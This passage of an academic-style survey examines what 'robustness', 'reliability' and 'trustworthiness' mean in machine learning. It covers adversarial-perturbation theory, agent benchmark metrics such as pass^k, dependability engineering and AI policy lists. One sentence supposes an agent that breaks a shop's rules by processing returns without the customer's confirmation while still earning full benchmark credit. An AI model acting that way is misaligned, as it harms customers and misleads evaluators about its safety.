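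| Adversarial examples | Share of pictures named correctly | Pixels, as an attacker chooses | Any change of up to 4 brightness steps out of 255 per pixel | A loss of 10 points |
| Distribution shift | Share of patients diagnosed correctly | Source of the X-rays | Scanners at ten named hospitals | A loss of 2 points |
| Rewording | Answer to a question | Wording of the question | Paraphrases that people judge to mean the same | No change in substance |

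The scheme would have prevented confusion over the two versions of ResNet-50 described earlier. With a tolerance of 10 points, the attack-trained version is robust to attack, where it loses 2 points, but not to blur, where it loses 39. The noise-trained version fails both tests, even though it names more blurred pictures correctly than the attack-trained version does. A different tolerance could change these results. Freiesleben and Grote let the user choose the tolerance, and they expect a program that supports medical decisions to need a much lower one than a program that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

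Freiesleben and Grote reject the idea that robustness is only a vague umbrella term for unrelated phenomena, because their definition fits all the varieties they examine. This shows that the varieties have a common form, but not that evidence of one is evidence of another. Water-resistant and shock-resistant watches also fit a single definition (the watch keeps time after a stated treatment), yet dropping a watch doesn't test whether it is water-resistant. Freiesleben and Grote themselves say that different uses call for different kinds of robustness, and that a domain covering every possible change makes little sense.

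The definition is also broad enough to cover properties that people usually classify differently. If the target is a prediction about a person and the modifier is that person's gender, the prediction is robust if it stays the same when the gender changes. Many researchers would call such a prediction fair. The target could also be the explanation a bank's program gives for refusing a loan. The scheme therefore works well for stating claims, but two claims that fit it may concern different constructs.

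*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) similarly argues, in mathematical terms, that a robustness claim is incomplete unless it specifies both the family of changes and how often each task comes up. The paper ties this requirement to a theorem meant to rule out universal robustness. The proof works only if failures are more common than the claim allows for, but the requirement is sensible without it.

#### Whether a robust answer has to be right

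People often don't specify whether a robust model must give correct answers or only unchanging ones. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, keep robustness separate from accuracy. By their definition, a program that calls every picture a cat is perfectly robust. It also gets a perfect score under the formula of Zhang and colleagues, because it ignores its input and so loses no accuracy when the pictures are blurred. Researchers more often report plain accuracy on the altered data. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (2025) describes this as the usual way to measure robustness to changes in the input data, but criticises it for lacking a theoretical justification.

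Tibo and colleagues show how the two ideas connect. Suppose a classifier has accuracy α on ordinary data, and altering the data changes the classifier's answer in a share δ of cases and the true answer in a share ε. Its accuracy on the altered data is then at least α − ε − δ. For example, a classifier that is 99% accurate and keeps its answer 95% of the time is right on at least 94% of the altered data if the true answer never changes. If the true answer changes in 20% of cases, that minimum falls to 74%.

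Tibo and colleagues also use their framework to explain an apparent disagreement in the literature. One group of researchers had argued that robustness and accuracy conflict, and another that they conflict only for attacks that produce unnatural inputs, unlike anything in the original data. Tibo and colleagues judge that such disputes come less from rival theories or evidence than from different ideas of what robustness should capture. This gives some support to the premise that people treat a label as the name of one thing, since specialists had compared results about different properties because both were called robustness.

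#### Why the margin cannot be the same everywhere

Even a fully specified robustness claim can be too strong to satisfy. Suppose someone wants a digit classifier whose answer never changes when a picture is altered by less than some fixed amount. Hornischer shows that this is impossible for a classifier that gives at least two different answers, if one can turn any realistic picture gradually into any other. Suppose the classifier calls a picture a 2, and someone changes that picture into a 7 in steps smaller than the fixed amount. The first step can't change the answer, so the classifier also calls the next picture a 2. The same is true of every later step, so the classifier ends up calling the 7 a 2.

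The classifier therefore has to be fragile somewhere, preferably on pictures that people also find ambiguous. In his main theorem, Hornischer derives a similar result without the gradual path, using four plausible principles about robust and trustworthy behaviour. He thinks that requiring a fixed margin is too strong and that letting the margin shrink without limit is too weak, and he regards a probabilistic version as a promising compromise.

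### Attacks that exclude each other

The fragility near an ambiguous digit affects any single kind of robustness. A separate problem arises when someone wants two kinds at once. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied it for attacks, using a measure called adversarial risk. A perturbation set S contains all the changes that an attacker may make to an input. For each input x with true answer y, one asks whether any allowed change r would make the classifier f wrong. The adversarial risk is the expected share of inputs for which the answer is yes:

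R(f; S) = E[ max over r in S of 1{f(x + r) ≠ y} ]

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. There are two natural ways to express the risk across several perturbation sets, S₁ to Sₙ, as one number. The average risk is the mean of the n separate risks. For the worst-case risk, the attacker can choose from all the sets for each input, so this risk equals the risk for the sets merged into one. The worst-case risk is never lower than the average, and it can be much higher. If one attack fools a classifier on half of all inputs and another fools it on the other half, the average risk is 50% and the worst-case risk is 100%. Tramèr and Boneh consider the worst-case risk the better measure for security and the average risk the clearer measure of a trade-off.

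Two of the perturbation sets Tramèr and Boneh study limit an attacker differently. An ℓ∞ budget (read "l-infinity") caps the change to each feature of the input, such as the brightness of one pixel, but lets the attacker change every feature at once. An ℓ₁ budget caps the sum of all the changes, so the attacker can use the whole budget on a single feature. They call two sets mutually exclusive if, in a problem with two possible answers, no classifier can get its average risk below one half, which a coin toss would achieve.

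#### A worked example

They prove that such pairs exist in a simple artificial problem. The true answer y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The classifier's inputs are one strong feature, which equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise, and d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. Each weak feature is a poor predictor of y on its own, but a classifier can predict y accurately by combining many of them.

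Let p₀ = 0.9, d = 100 and η = 0.2. The attacker has either an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.4 or an ℓ₁ budget of 2.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is wrong 10% of the time when there is no attack. The ℓ∞ attacker can move the strong feature from 1 to 0.6, which leaves its sign unchanged, so the error rate stays at 10%. The ℓ₁ attacker can use the whole budget to move the strong feature from 1 to −1, which makes the classifier wrong every time.

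Another classifier adds up the weak features and predicts the sign of the total. When y is +1, the total has a mean of 100 × 0.2 = 20 and a standard deviation of √100 = 10, so it falls below zero, and the classifier errs, about 2.3% of the time. The ℓ₁ attacker can lower the total by only 2, to a mean of 18, which raises the error rate to 3.6%. The ℓ∞ attacker can lower each of the 100 features by 0.4, which reduces the mean total to −20 and raises the error rate to 97.7%.

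| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ₁ attack | Average risk | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 10% | 10% | 100% | 55% | 100% |
| Sum of weak features | 2.3% | 97.7% | 3.6% | 50.7% | 97.7% |
| Always answers +1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both sensible classifiers have a slightly higher average risk than a program that ignores its input, and a much higher worst-case risk. Each would still look excellent on a leaderboard that tested only the attack it withstands.

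Tramèr and Boneh prove in their Theorem 1 that every classifier for this problem, even one that combines the two kinds of feature, has an average risk of at least one half when the ℓ∞ budget is 2η and the ℓ₁ budget is 2.

When the true answer is +1 and the ℓ∞ attacker lowers every weak feature by 0.4, the weak features look exactly as they would if the answer were −1, while the strong feature still points to +1 nine times in ten. When the true answer is −1 and the ℓ₁ attacker reverses the strong feature, that feature also points to +1 nine times in ten, and the untouched weak features look like those of −1. No classifier can tell these two cases apart, although the right answers are opposite. Whatever share of the inputs it gets right in one case, it gets wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 1. The same holds with +1 and −1 exchanged. Averaged over both answers and both attacks,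 the error rate is therefore at least one half, and a better attack could only raise it.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for ℓ∞ attacks and small rotations or shifts of an image. An attacker who shifts the image can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. The lower bound on average risk approaches one half as the number of possible hiding places grows.

#### What happened with real pictures

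The artificial problem guarantees a conflict because its strong feature survives one attack and its weak features survive the other. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such problems are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. So they also trained classifiers on MNIST, which contains small images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs. They trained some classifiers against one kind of attack and others against several kinds together.

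Classifiers trained to resist several kinds of attack usually had error rates 5 to 10 points higher than classifiers trained against each attack alone. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained only against ℓ∞ attacks classified 71.0% of pictures correctly under those attacks, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose between ℓ∞ and ℓ₁ for each picture. The best classifier trained against both got 61.1% right under the same choice of attacks. A classifier trained only against ℓ₁ attacks got 66.2% right under those attacks, so a single classifier trained against both could have reached 66.2% if there were no trade-off.

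These results are much milder than the theorem. Joint training lost about five points, but the resulting classifier was far more robust to the pair of attacks than the one trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. Tramèr and Boneh also found that, for most individual images, either every kind of attack failed or every kind succeeded, which suggests that some images are easy to classify robustly whatever the attack. The failures therefore have something in common, even though training against one attack does not fully protect against the others.

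Results were worse on the digits, where classifiers trained against three kinds of attack at once got only about half right when the testers used strong enough attacks. Weaker tests had made them look better. Many attacks follow the classifier's gradient, which indicates the small change to the input that would raise its error fastest. These classifiers had learned to respond so little to small changes that the gradient gave no useful direction, but attacks that did not use gradients succeeded. A robustness score therefore depends on the strength of the attack as well as on the perturbation set.

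Testing each kind of change separately can also miss failures. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker combine a smaller rotation or shift with a smaller ℓ∞ change. When the attacker had to choose one or the other, accuracy was 65.7% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on the digits. When the attacker could combine them, it fell to 56.0% and 62.6%. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ₁ changes made less difference, lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.1% to 58.0%. A robustness index made of separate parts would need to include some combinations of changes.

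### Changes that a model should notice

All these tests count a change of answer as a failure, which is reasonable only if the right answer has stayed the same. But a large enough change to a picture of a 3 can turn it into a 5. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two opposite errors. A classifier is too sensitive if it changes its answer when people would not, and too invariant if it keeps its answer when people would change theirs. The usual definition of adversarial robustness penalises only excess sensitivity.

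The conflict comes from how researchers measure the size of a change. For any picture, the smallest change that makes people see a different object has some size ε*. If a classifier must keep its answer for all changes up to a limit above ε*, it must misclassify that new object. If the limit is below ε*, the classifier may still give wrong answers after larger changes that people would consider irrelevant, such as faint noise spread over the whole picture.

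A measure of distance that matched human perception would remove the conflict. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the recognition problem, because a program could use it to classify any picture by finding the closest labelled one.

Researchers used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to test whether limited changes to an image could make people see a different digit. A program altered 100 digits toward the nearest example of a different digit, and one of the researchers altered 50 more by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. When each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by at most 0.4 (an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4), people saw a new digit in 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the hand-made ones.

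Tramèr and colleagues gave these pictures to a classifier with a mathematical certificate, its designers' proof that it would give the test set's original label for at least 87% of the digits under any change within that budget. The classifier agreed with people on 12% of the hand-made examples. On the automated examples, it agreed with them in 60% of cases according to the paper's introduction, or 63% according to its detailed results. A program that never changed its original answers would have scored about 12% on the hand-made examples and 63% on the automated ones.

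The proof was correct, and the classifier kept the original label on 96% of the automated examples. But under the certificate, the original label counts as correct even where people now see a different digit. In Tibo and colleagues' terms, this assumes that ε is zero, and for these pictures ε was large.

Other classifiers showed the same pattern. Among the automatically generated examples that changed how people labelled the digit, an undefended classifier agreed with people on 51%. One built to resist attacks agreed on only 8%, although it had scored 60% on the standard robustness test with the same limit on the size of changes. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of classifiers against larger and larger changes, agreement with people on the altered digits fell as standard robustness rose. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the problem, but classifiers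 trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

This is a stronger example than the noise-trained and attack-trained ResNets, which had only learned different things. Here, as researchers raised the benchmark score step by step, a different failure that also falls under "robustness" got worse.

It is less clear how far the result extends beyond handwritten digits. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which classifiers could withstand large changes. A budget of 0.4 lets an attacker change each pixel by up to 40% of the full brightness range, whereas Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 used less than 2%. Changes that small would rarely turn one object into another.

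In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues predicted that the problem would reach photographs once classifiers became robust enough. In their example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is no larger a change, by a common measure, than random noise that viewers would not notice. They also suspected that some CIFAR-10 defences designed for larger changes were already too robust.

### Newer image models and language models

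Work from 2025 and 2026 supports a moderate version of these conclusions for larger image models. In the survey by Hesse and colleagues and the fine-tuning experiments on vision Transformers, both described earlier, improvements in one kind of robustness often did not carry over to another and sometimes came with a loss in it. Neither result shows the kind of mutual exclusion in Theorem 1.

The 2026 comparison of people with classifiers trained to resist attack is less direct evidence about excess invariance. The classifiers' resistance to attack had not made them match human judgements about which differences matter. But the artificial pictures were not made through small alterations designed to change the right answer, so the experiment does not test the prediction about photographs.

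The same two errors can probably occur with text. A model ought to give the same advice when a patient rewords a question about a medicine, and different advice when the patient adds "not". Only the "not" alters the meaning, even though the rewording changes more words. A test that rewards a model for repeating its answer across similar-looking prompts could therefore favor models that miss a word that matters. Testers can guard against this by including pairs of prompts that look alike but need different answers, as Wang and colleagues did in their fairness benchmark.

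Software for testing robustness still mostly covers one of the term's older meanings, resistance to attack. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) identifies 28 such tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, released between 2016 and 2025. Most deal with evasion attacks, in which someone alters the input to a finished model to make it err. Support for language models is more limited. Only five of the tools had received any change to their main code in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. The inactive ones include CleverHans, a library for testing models under attack, which had more than 6,400 GitHub stars.

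This pattern fits the claim that research concentrates on whichever part of a label is easiest to measure. An evasion attack needs only a trained model, a way to measure changes to the input and a limit on their size, whereas a test of distribution shift needs new data, for example from another hospital or year. But there are other possible explanations. Freiesleben and Grote suggest that machine-learning conferences favour concise, well-defined problems, which would encourage narrow tests whatever researchers called them. The search was for robustness tools, so it could also have missed software that tests language models for jailbreaks but is labelled as safety or security.

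## Reliability from dependable machines to AI agents

Engineers who build fault-tolerant computers settled on definitions for reliability and its neighbours long before anyone tested a language model. In 1980 two professional associations formed a joint committee on terminology. In 2004 Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published the definitions that grew out of its work. Their umbrella term is dependability, the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. It covers five attributes:

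- **Availability** is readiness to give correct service.
- **Reliability** is continuity of correct service.
- **Safety** is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and their surroundings.
- **Integrity** is the absence of improper changes to the system.
- **Maintainability** is the ability to undergo repairs and modifications.

A system's availability and the continuity of its service can vary separately. A server that fails for one second every hour is available 99.97% of the time, but it can't run a two-hour job without interruption. A machine that runs for a year and then needs a month of repairs is available only 92% of the time, but it runs far longer between failures. Some attributes also conflict. For example, shutting down a power station at every doubtful reading makes it safer but less available. Avižienis and colleagues therefore wanted each system's specification to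 state how often and how badly it may fail on each attribute. They acknowledged that engineers had not agreed on how to measure dependability.

New labels kept appearing despite the committee's work. Avižienis and colleagues compared dependability with "trustworthiness", "survivability" and "high confidence" and judged all four essentially equivalent in their goals, which would make them a case of the jangle fallacy. They also found that an international standard defined dependability mainly as availability, which is only one part of it. The industry writing the definition emphasized availability because it was the main concern of telephone companies at the time.

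### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) criticises engineers for assuming that a reliable system must be safe. She defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents. A chemical plant that runs without interruption while leaking poison is reliable but unsafe. A train that never moves is safe because it will not crash into anything, but it is useless.

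An accident can happen even when every part works. When the Mars Polar Lander's legs unfolded during descent, they produced a spurious signal, which was normal for that equipment. The software treated the signal as proof of landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines. More reliable parts would not have saved the spacecraft, because the legs and the software both met their requirements.

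Greater reliability can even reduce safety. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it does more damage when it bursts because the pressure inside is higher. Safety requirements can also conflict with one another. Train doors must stay shut unless the train has stopped at a platform, yet they must open anywhere in an emergency.

The confusion of reliability with safety has also affected research on organisations. Some sociologists use the name "high reliability organizations" for hazardous operations with long records of safety, such as air traffic control. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that employees can do their jobs very reliably and still compromise safety, if those jobs serve production. They also reject putting safety above everything else, since a space agency that did so would never launch a spacecraft.

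### Four meanings in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers use "reliability" in at least four ways, one of which is calibrated confidence. A reliability diagram groups a model's answers by the model's reported confidence and shows what share of each group was right. As with the risk scores discussed earlier, a model is perfectly calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy in every group. A model that is right only 10% of the time can therefore be perfectly calibrated, if it always reports 10% confidence.

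Reliability can also mean accuracy that holds steady from one run to the next. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating software, on ordinary business programs. On one task, two models had the same best score of 0.80, but one of them, Qwen, scored only 0.10 on another run. *SaaS-Bench* describes such models as having different "reliability profiles".

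In a stricter sense, an agent is reliable only if it succeeds on the same task every time. *CAST* (2026), a method for training agents described as reliable in its title, uses this standard. The last sense is the statistical one introduced earlier, the repeatability of a test's results. *VitaBench* (2025) reports this kind of reliability for its simulated customers and its automatic grader.

An agent can get nearly the same overall score on every run even when its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test cases. The overall score averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. The agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 on some runs but not others. The overall score stayed stable because the failures roughly balanced out from run to run.

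"Error" has a similar double meaning. To a dependability engineer, an error is a faulty internal state that may lead to a failure. In machine learning, it is usually the difference between a model's output and the right answer. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by experts from aviation, rail and car companies, needs footnotes to keep the two meanings apart.

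### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an agent has probability p of completing a task on each try, and the tries are independent. Its chances over k tries are

at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

success every time = pᵏ

With p = 0.8 and k = 8, the first is above 99.999% and the second is about 17%.

The first measure, called pass@k, became common in tests of code writing, where a programmer can run several attempts through automatic checks and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the second, pass^k, for customer service, where a customer who is wrongly refused a refund gains nothing from the seven other runs in which the agent would have paid it. In the benchmark, a simulated customer asks for something like a refund or a flight change, and the agent succeeds if it leaves the company's database in the one correct state and tells the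 customer what they need to know.

Agent benchmarks usually report pass@1 as their main result, rather than either of these measures. Pass@1 is the average success rate on a single try, which both formulas give when k is 1. Yao and colleagues also use it as their default. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) write in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most papers calculate it from only one run of each task.

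The choice of measure affects how large an improvement looks. If an agent's success rate on one try rises from 80% to 90%, its chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries barely changes, because it was already near 100%, while its chance of succeeding on all eight rises from 17% to 43%. A weaker agent that improves from 30% to 50% on one try gains 20 points but still succeeds on all eight less than 1% of the time. To succeed on all eight tries 90% of the time, an agent needs a success rate of about 98.7% on each try.

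Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so putting the average success rate into these formulas gives misleading results. An agent that always completes 80% of the tasks and never completes the rest scores 80% on pass@1, pass@8 and pass^8. To estimate pass^k, researchers therefore run each task n times and count the c successes. They calculate the share of possible sets of k runs that contain only successes, C(c, k)/C(n, k), and average it over the tasks. The last column below shows what pass^k would have been if every task had been equally hard for the agent.

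| Agent and benchmark | k | One try | At least once | Every time | Every time, if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, τ-bench retail | 8 | 61% | not given | 25% | 2% |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-Bench Verified | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-Bench Verified | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 10% |
| Kimi-K3, E-Bench | 3 | 73.8% | 87.6% | 58.8% | 40% |

The two middle rows come from Bjarnason and colleagues, who tested agents on repairing software. The last row comes from *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on changing records in realistic products. Real agents are much more consistent than the simple formula suggests, because they nearly always complete some tasks and nearly always fail others. But the gaps are still large. Kimi-K3 had the best average on E-Bench, yet it failed at least once in three tries on about 41% of the tasks.

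Chance also affects the reported averages. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each set-up ten times on 500 tasks, for 60,000 attempts in all. Single-run scores for the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a published gain of two or three points may be luck. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and setting it to zero did not remove the variation. In one set-up with DeepSWE-preview, it also lowered average success from 31.4% to 20.4%.

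Even a perfect pass^k would not show that an agent was safe. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the shop's rules by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still get full credit. It could do this on every run and, like Leveson's chemical plant, be reliable without being safe.

Researchers also use different names for this measure. Yao and colleagues say that pass^k captures reliability, but also that it measures "consistency and robustness". *T1-Bench* (2026) reports it under robustness but says it measures consistency and reliability. *SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^k by pass@1 and calls the ratio robustness. An agent that always completed the same tenth of the tasks and failed the rest would have a ratio of 1.

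### Splitting agent reliability into parts

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to separate these meanings. It draws on standards from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries and divides agent reliability into four dimensions, with twelve metrics in all.

| Dimension | What the metrics compare |
|---|---|
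| Consistency | Outcomes, actions and costs across repeated runs |
| Robustness | Accuracy under tool faults, changed data formats or reworded requests, against normal accuracy |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence after a task, against whether it succeeded |
| Safety | How often the agent broke set rules, and how severe the violations were |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves web browsing and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, each five times. They also reworded every request in five ways and made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 20%. GPT-4o judged the rule violations.

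Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Some parts of reliability improved more than others. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their confidence came closer to their real success rate. Most models already handled tool faults and changed formats well, but some still did worse when a request was reworded. Consistency improved little. Discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to tasks the agent would complete than to tasks it would fail, also improved little on GAIA and got worse in some recent models. A user of such a model may know that it fails a quarter of its tasks but be unable to tell from its confidence which ones to check.

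Some of the lag in consistency may come from the way Rabanser and colleagues measure it. For each task, they take the share of successful runs, p̂, and compute a score of (2p̂ − 1)². An agent that succeeds on all five runs scores 1, as does an agent that fails on all five. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. If an old model fails a task on all five runs and a new model succeeds on three, consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.04, even though pass^k cannot have fallen. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that this is because larger models have more ways to do a task. The formula may also contribute, since it counts a weak model that always fails as consistent.

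The design is deliberate, because Rabanser and colleagues want reliability to be independent of accuracy. They argue that an agent which always fails the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails at random. To the objection that a capable enough agent will be reliable anyway, they reply that this holds only near perfect accuracy, which agents have not reached. (Some of the calibration gains may themselves reflect higher accuracy.)

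Faults in a benchmark can also look like faults in an agent. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so the study used only the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks raised the predictability scores, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

### A remedy or another umbrella

Splitting reliability into dimensions makes claims of progress easier to check. Readers can see, for example, that calibration improved while discrimination stalled and still needs work, which a single reliability figure would not show. The dimensions can also be combined into an index. Rabanser and colleagues let users choose the weights because consistency is not always useful, as with a brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time.

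But they also publish an overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. The decision is sensible, but it makes their main finding easy to misread. The abstract lists safety as one of the four dimensions of reliability and then reports only small improvements in reliability, although safety was among the things that improved noticeably. Avižienis and colleagues treat safety and reliability as separate attributes, so under their scheme the same results would show a clear gain in safety and a small one in reliability.

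Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that "our umbrella overlaps substantially with dependability" and describe their metrics as a working measurement rather than a new definition. They exclude availability and maintainability, which they treat as matters for the people who run the servers, and avoid the word "trustworthiness" because it also covers fairness and privacy.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adds recoverability and governability to the four dimensions. It also requires sound reasoning, so a right answer reached by invalid steps counts as a failure, while an agent that notices a gap in its evidence and hands the task to a person counts as reliable. On a τ-bench task that requires a change to the database, the right answer would pass and the handoff would fail.

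To limit loose claims, Pan and colleagues propose that a reliability claim should state what counts as a failure, under which conditions the system will operate, and what evidence supports the claim. In their view, that evidence no longer holds once the model or its tools change. Rabanser and colleagues accept this as a long-term aim, but they doubt that anyone can yet do it for agents that may encounter any web page or instruction, and they prefer to measure first. The two positions are compatible for an agent with a narrow job, such as changing airline bookings, where an operator can list the permitted actions and count the failures.

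The new set of twelve metrics is also being presented under other labels. Princeton University researchers included it in a response to a consultation on agent security, arguing that agents fail even without an attacker, though the study behind the metrics tested no attacks. Reviewers' comments led Rabanser and colleagues to consider a title that stressed measurement over definition, but they kept the old one because the preprint had already gathered citations and attention under it.

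## Trustworthiness as a list of qualities

In 2004 Avižienis and colleagues judged "trustworthiness" to be much the same as dependability. In AI policy the term has since come to cover fairness, transparency, accountability and, on one list, the well-being of society and the environment. Official bodies mostly explain the term by listing such qualities, and researchers have turned parts of the lists into benchmarks.

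### From computer security to AI policy

The word "trustworthiness" came to AI from computer security. The National Research Council's *Trust in Cyberspace* (1999) examined the telephone network, the Internet and similar systems. It calls a system trustworthy if it does what people expect, and nothing else, despite disruption, human error and hostile attack. It lists six qualities of trustworthiness: correctness, reliability, security, privacy, safety and survivability.

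The committee wanted a broad term because specialists had formed separate communities around the narrower ones, each with its own priorities. It argued that users trust or distrust a system as a whole. In January 1990 a programming error at the telephone company AT&T blocked an estimated five million calls over nine hours. In July 1997 an operator installed a corrupted database and cut off roughly a million Internet sites. Neither failure involved an attacker, so a programme devoted only to stopping attackers would not have addressed them.

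The committee also warned that improving one quality can damage another. Refusing everyone access to a database keeps it confidential but makes it unavailable. Keeping copies on several machines protects against breakdowns but gives an attacker more places to break in.

It also observed that the market had done best on qualities that buyers and sellers could easily evaluate, such as reliability, and worse on security. Security was hard even to observe. When a defence agency attacked military computers as a test, the results indicated that only about 1 attack in 150 was both detected and reported. This resembles the claim that work concentrates on whatever is easiest to measure, but buyers did not need an umbrella term to prefer reliability, because they could see when a product stopped working.

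Three years later, in January 2002, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates sent all staff a memo on "Trustworthy Computing", which The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reprints in full. Gates named availability, security and privacy as key aspects and called trustworthiness "a much broader concept than security". Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) lists four "pillars": security, privacy, reliability and business practices, the last of which is a quality of a company rather than of its software.

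In practice, Microsoft's programme began with security. Gates told staff to choose security whenever it competed with new features. According to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002): "Trustworthy Computing"*, a conference slide based on a newspaper report, 7,000 programmers were to stop development that February for security training. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) contrasted trustworthiness with performance goals and feature lists, whose progress is easier to track, and gave readers a guide for judging Microsoft's progress on security. The narrowing to security had an obvious cause apart from the label, since several computer viruses had just embarrassed the company. The broad term may have helped security, which had been neglected, by giving it the backing of the whole firm.

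### The lists side by side

In 2018 the European Commission appointed a group of 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) lists ten requirements. The group received more than 500 public comments on the draft and reduced the list to seven in the final version, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises. It merged eight of the original requirements into four, combining robustness with safety, for example, and privacy with data governance. It kept transparency and accountability, and added societal and environmental well-being.

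The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised its list in a similar way. Its *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021) discusses eight characteristics of trustworthy AI that the agency had proposed earlier that year. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) has seven. It pairs validity with reliability, security with resilience, accountability with transparency, and explainability with interpretability. It lists safety, privacy and fairness separately, and fairness includes the management of harmful bias. NIST took several definitions from a 2022 vocabulary by two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, which describes trustworthiness as an ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way.

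In the table, "yes" means that a list names the quality in a heading or an entry of its own.

| Quality | National Research Council, 1999 | EU expert group, 2019 | ISO/IEC vocabulary, 2022 | NIST, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness or accuracy | Yes | Under robustness and safety | Yes | Under valid and reliable |
| Reliability | Yes | Under robustness and safety | Yes | Yes |
| Robustness | No | Yes | Yes | Under valid and reliable |
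| Safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security | Yes | Under robustness and safety | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accountability | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human oversight | No | Yes | As controllability | Under safety |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No | Yes | Danger to the environment only | Danger to the environment only |

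Only safety and privacy have a "yes" in every column. Fairness, transparency and accountability are missing from the 1999 list, which was about networks that carry messages rather than programs that make decisions about people.

The headings also divide the failure types differently. The EU requirement called "technical robustness and safety" covers resilience, security, safety, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. Leveson's reliable but unsafe chemical plant would meet the reliability part of this requirement but not the safety part. NIST gives safety its own heading but splits robustness between two others. It treats general robustness as part of being valid and reliable, and lists adversarial examples among security concerns. The noise-trained ResNet-50 described earlier would therefore get credit mainly for validity and reliability, and the attack-trained version mainly for security.

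The EU list includes explanation as a single matter under transparency, while NIST separates three questions. Transparency covers what happened in a system, explainability covers how the system reached a decision, and interpretability covers why it did so and what the result means to the user. A program that keeps a full log of its calculations that nobody can follow might do well on transparency and badly on the other two.

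The number of headings is therefore a poor measure of how much a list requires. The EU guidelines did not become less strict when they went from ten requirements to seven. But for anyone who gave each heading equal weight, robustness and safety would fall from a fifth of the total in the draft to a seventh in the final version.

#### Trade-offs within the lists

NIST acknowledges that its characteristics can conflict, warning that "tradeoffs are usually involved, rarely do all characteristics apply in every setting". A model that people can interpret may reveal private information, and a more accurate model may be harder to interpret. When data are scarce, techniques that protect privacy can lower accuracy, which in turn affects fairness. The EU draft adds that transparency can help people misuse a system, and that finding and correcting bias may conflict with protecting privacy. For instance,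 an auditor usually needs to know applicants' ethnicity to check whether a lender treats ethnic groups alike.

NIST adds that analysing such conflicts does "not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff". The answer depends on the values at stake in each use, and NIST asks organisations to decide openly and give their reasons. Its list is an index, in the sense introduced earlier, but NIST does not assign weights to the qualities.

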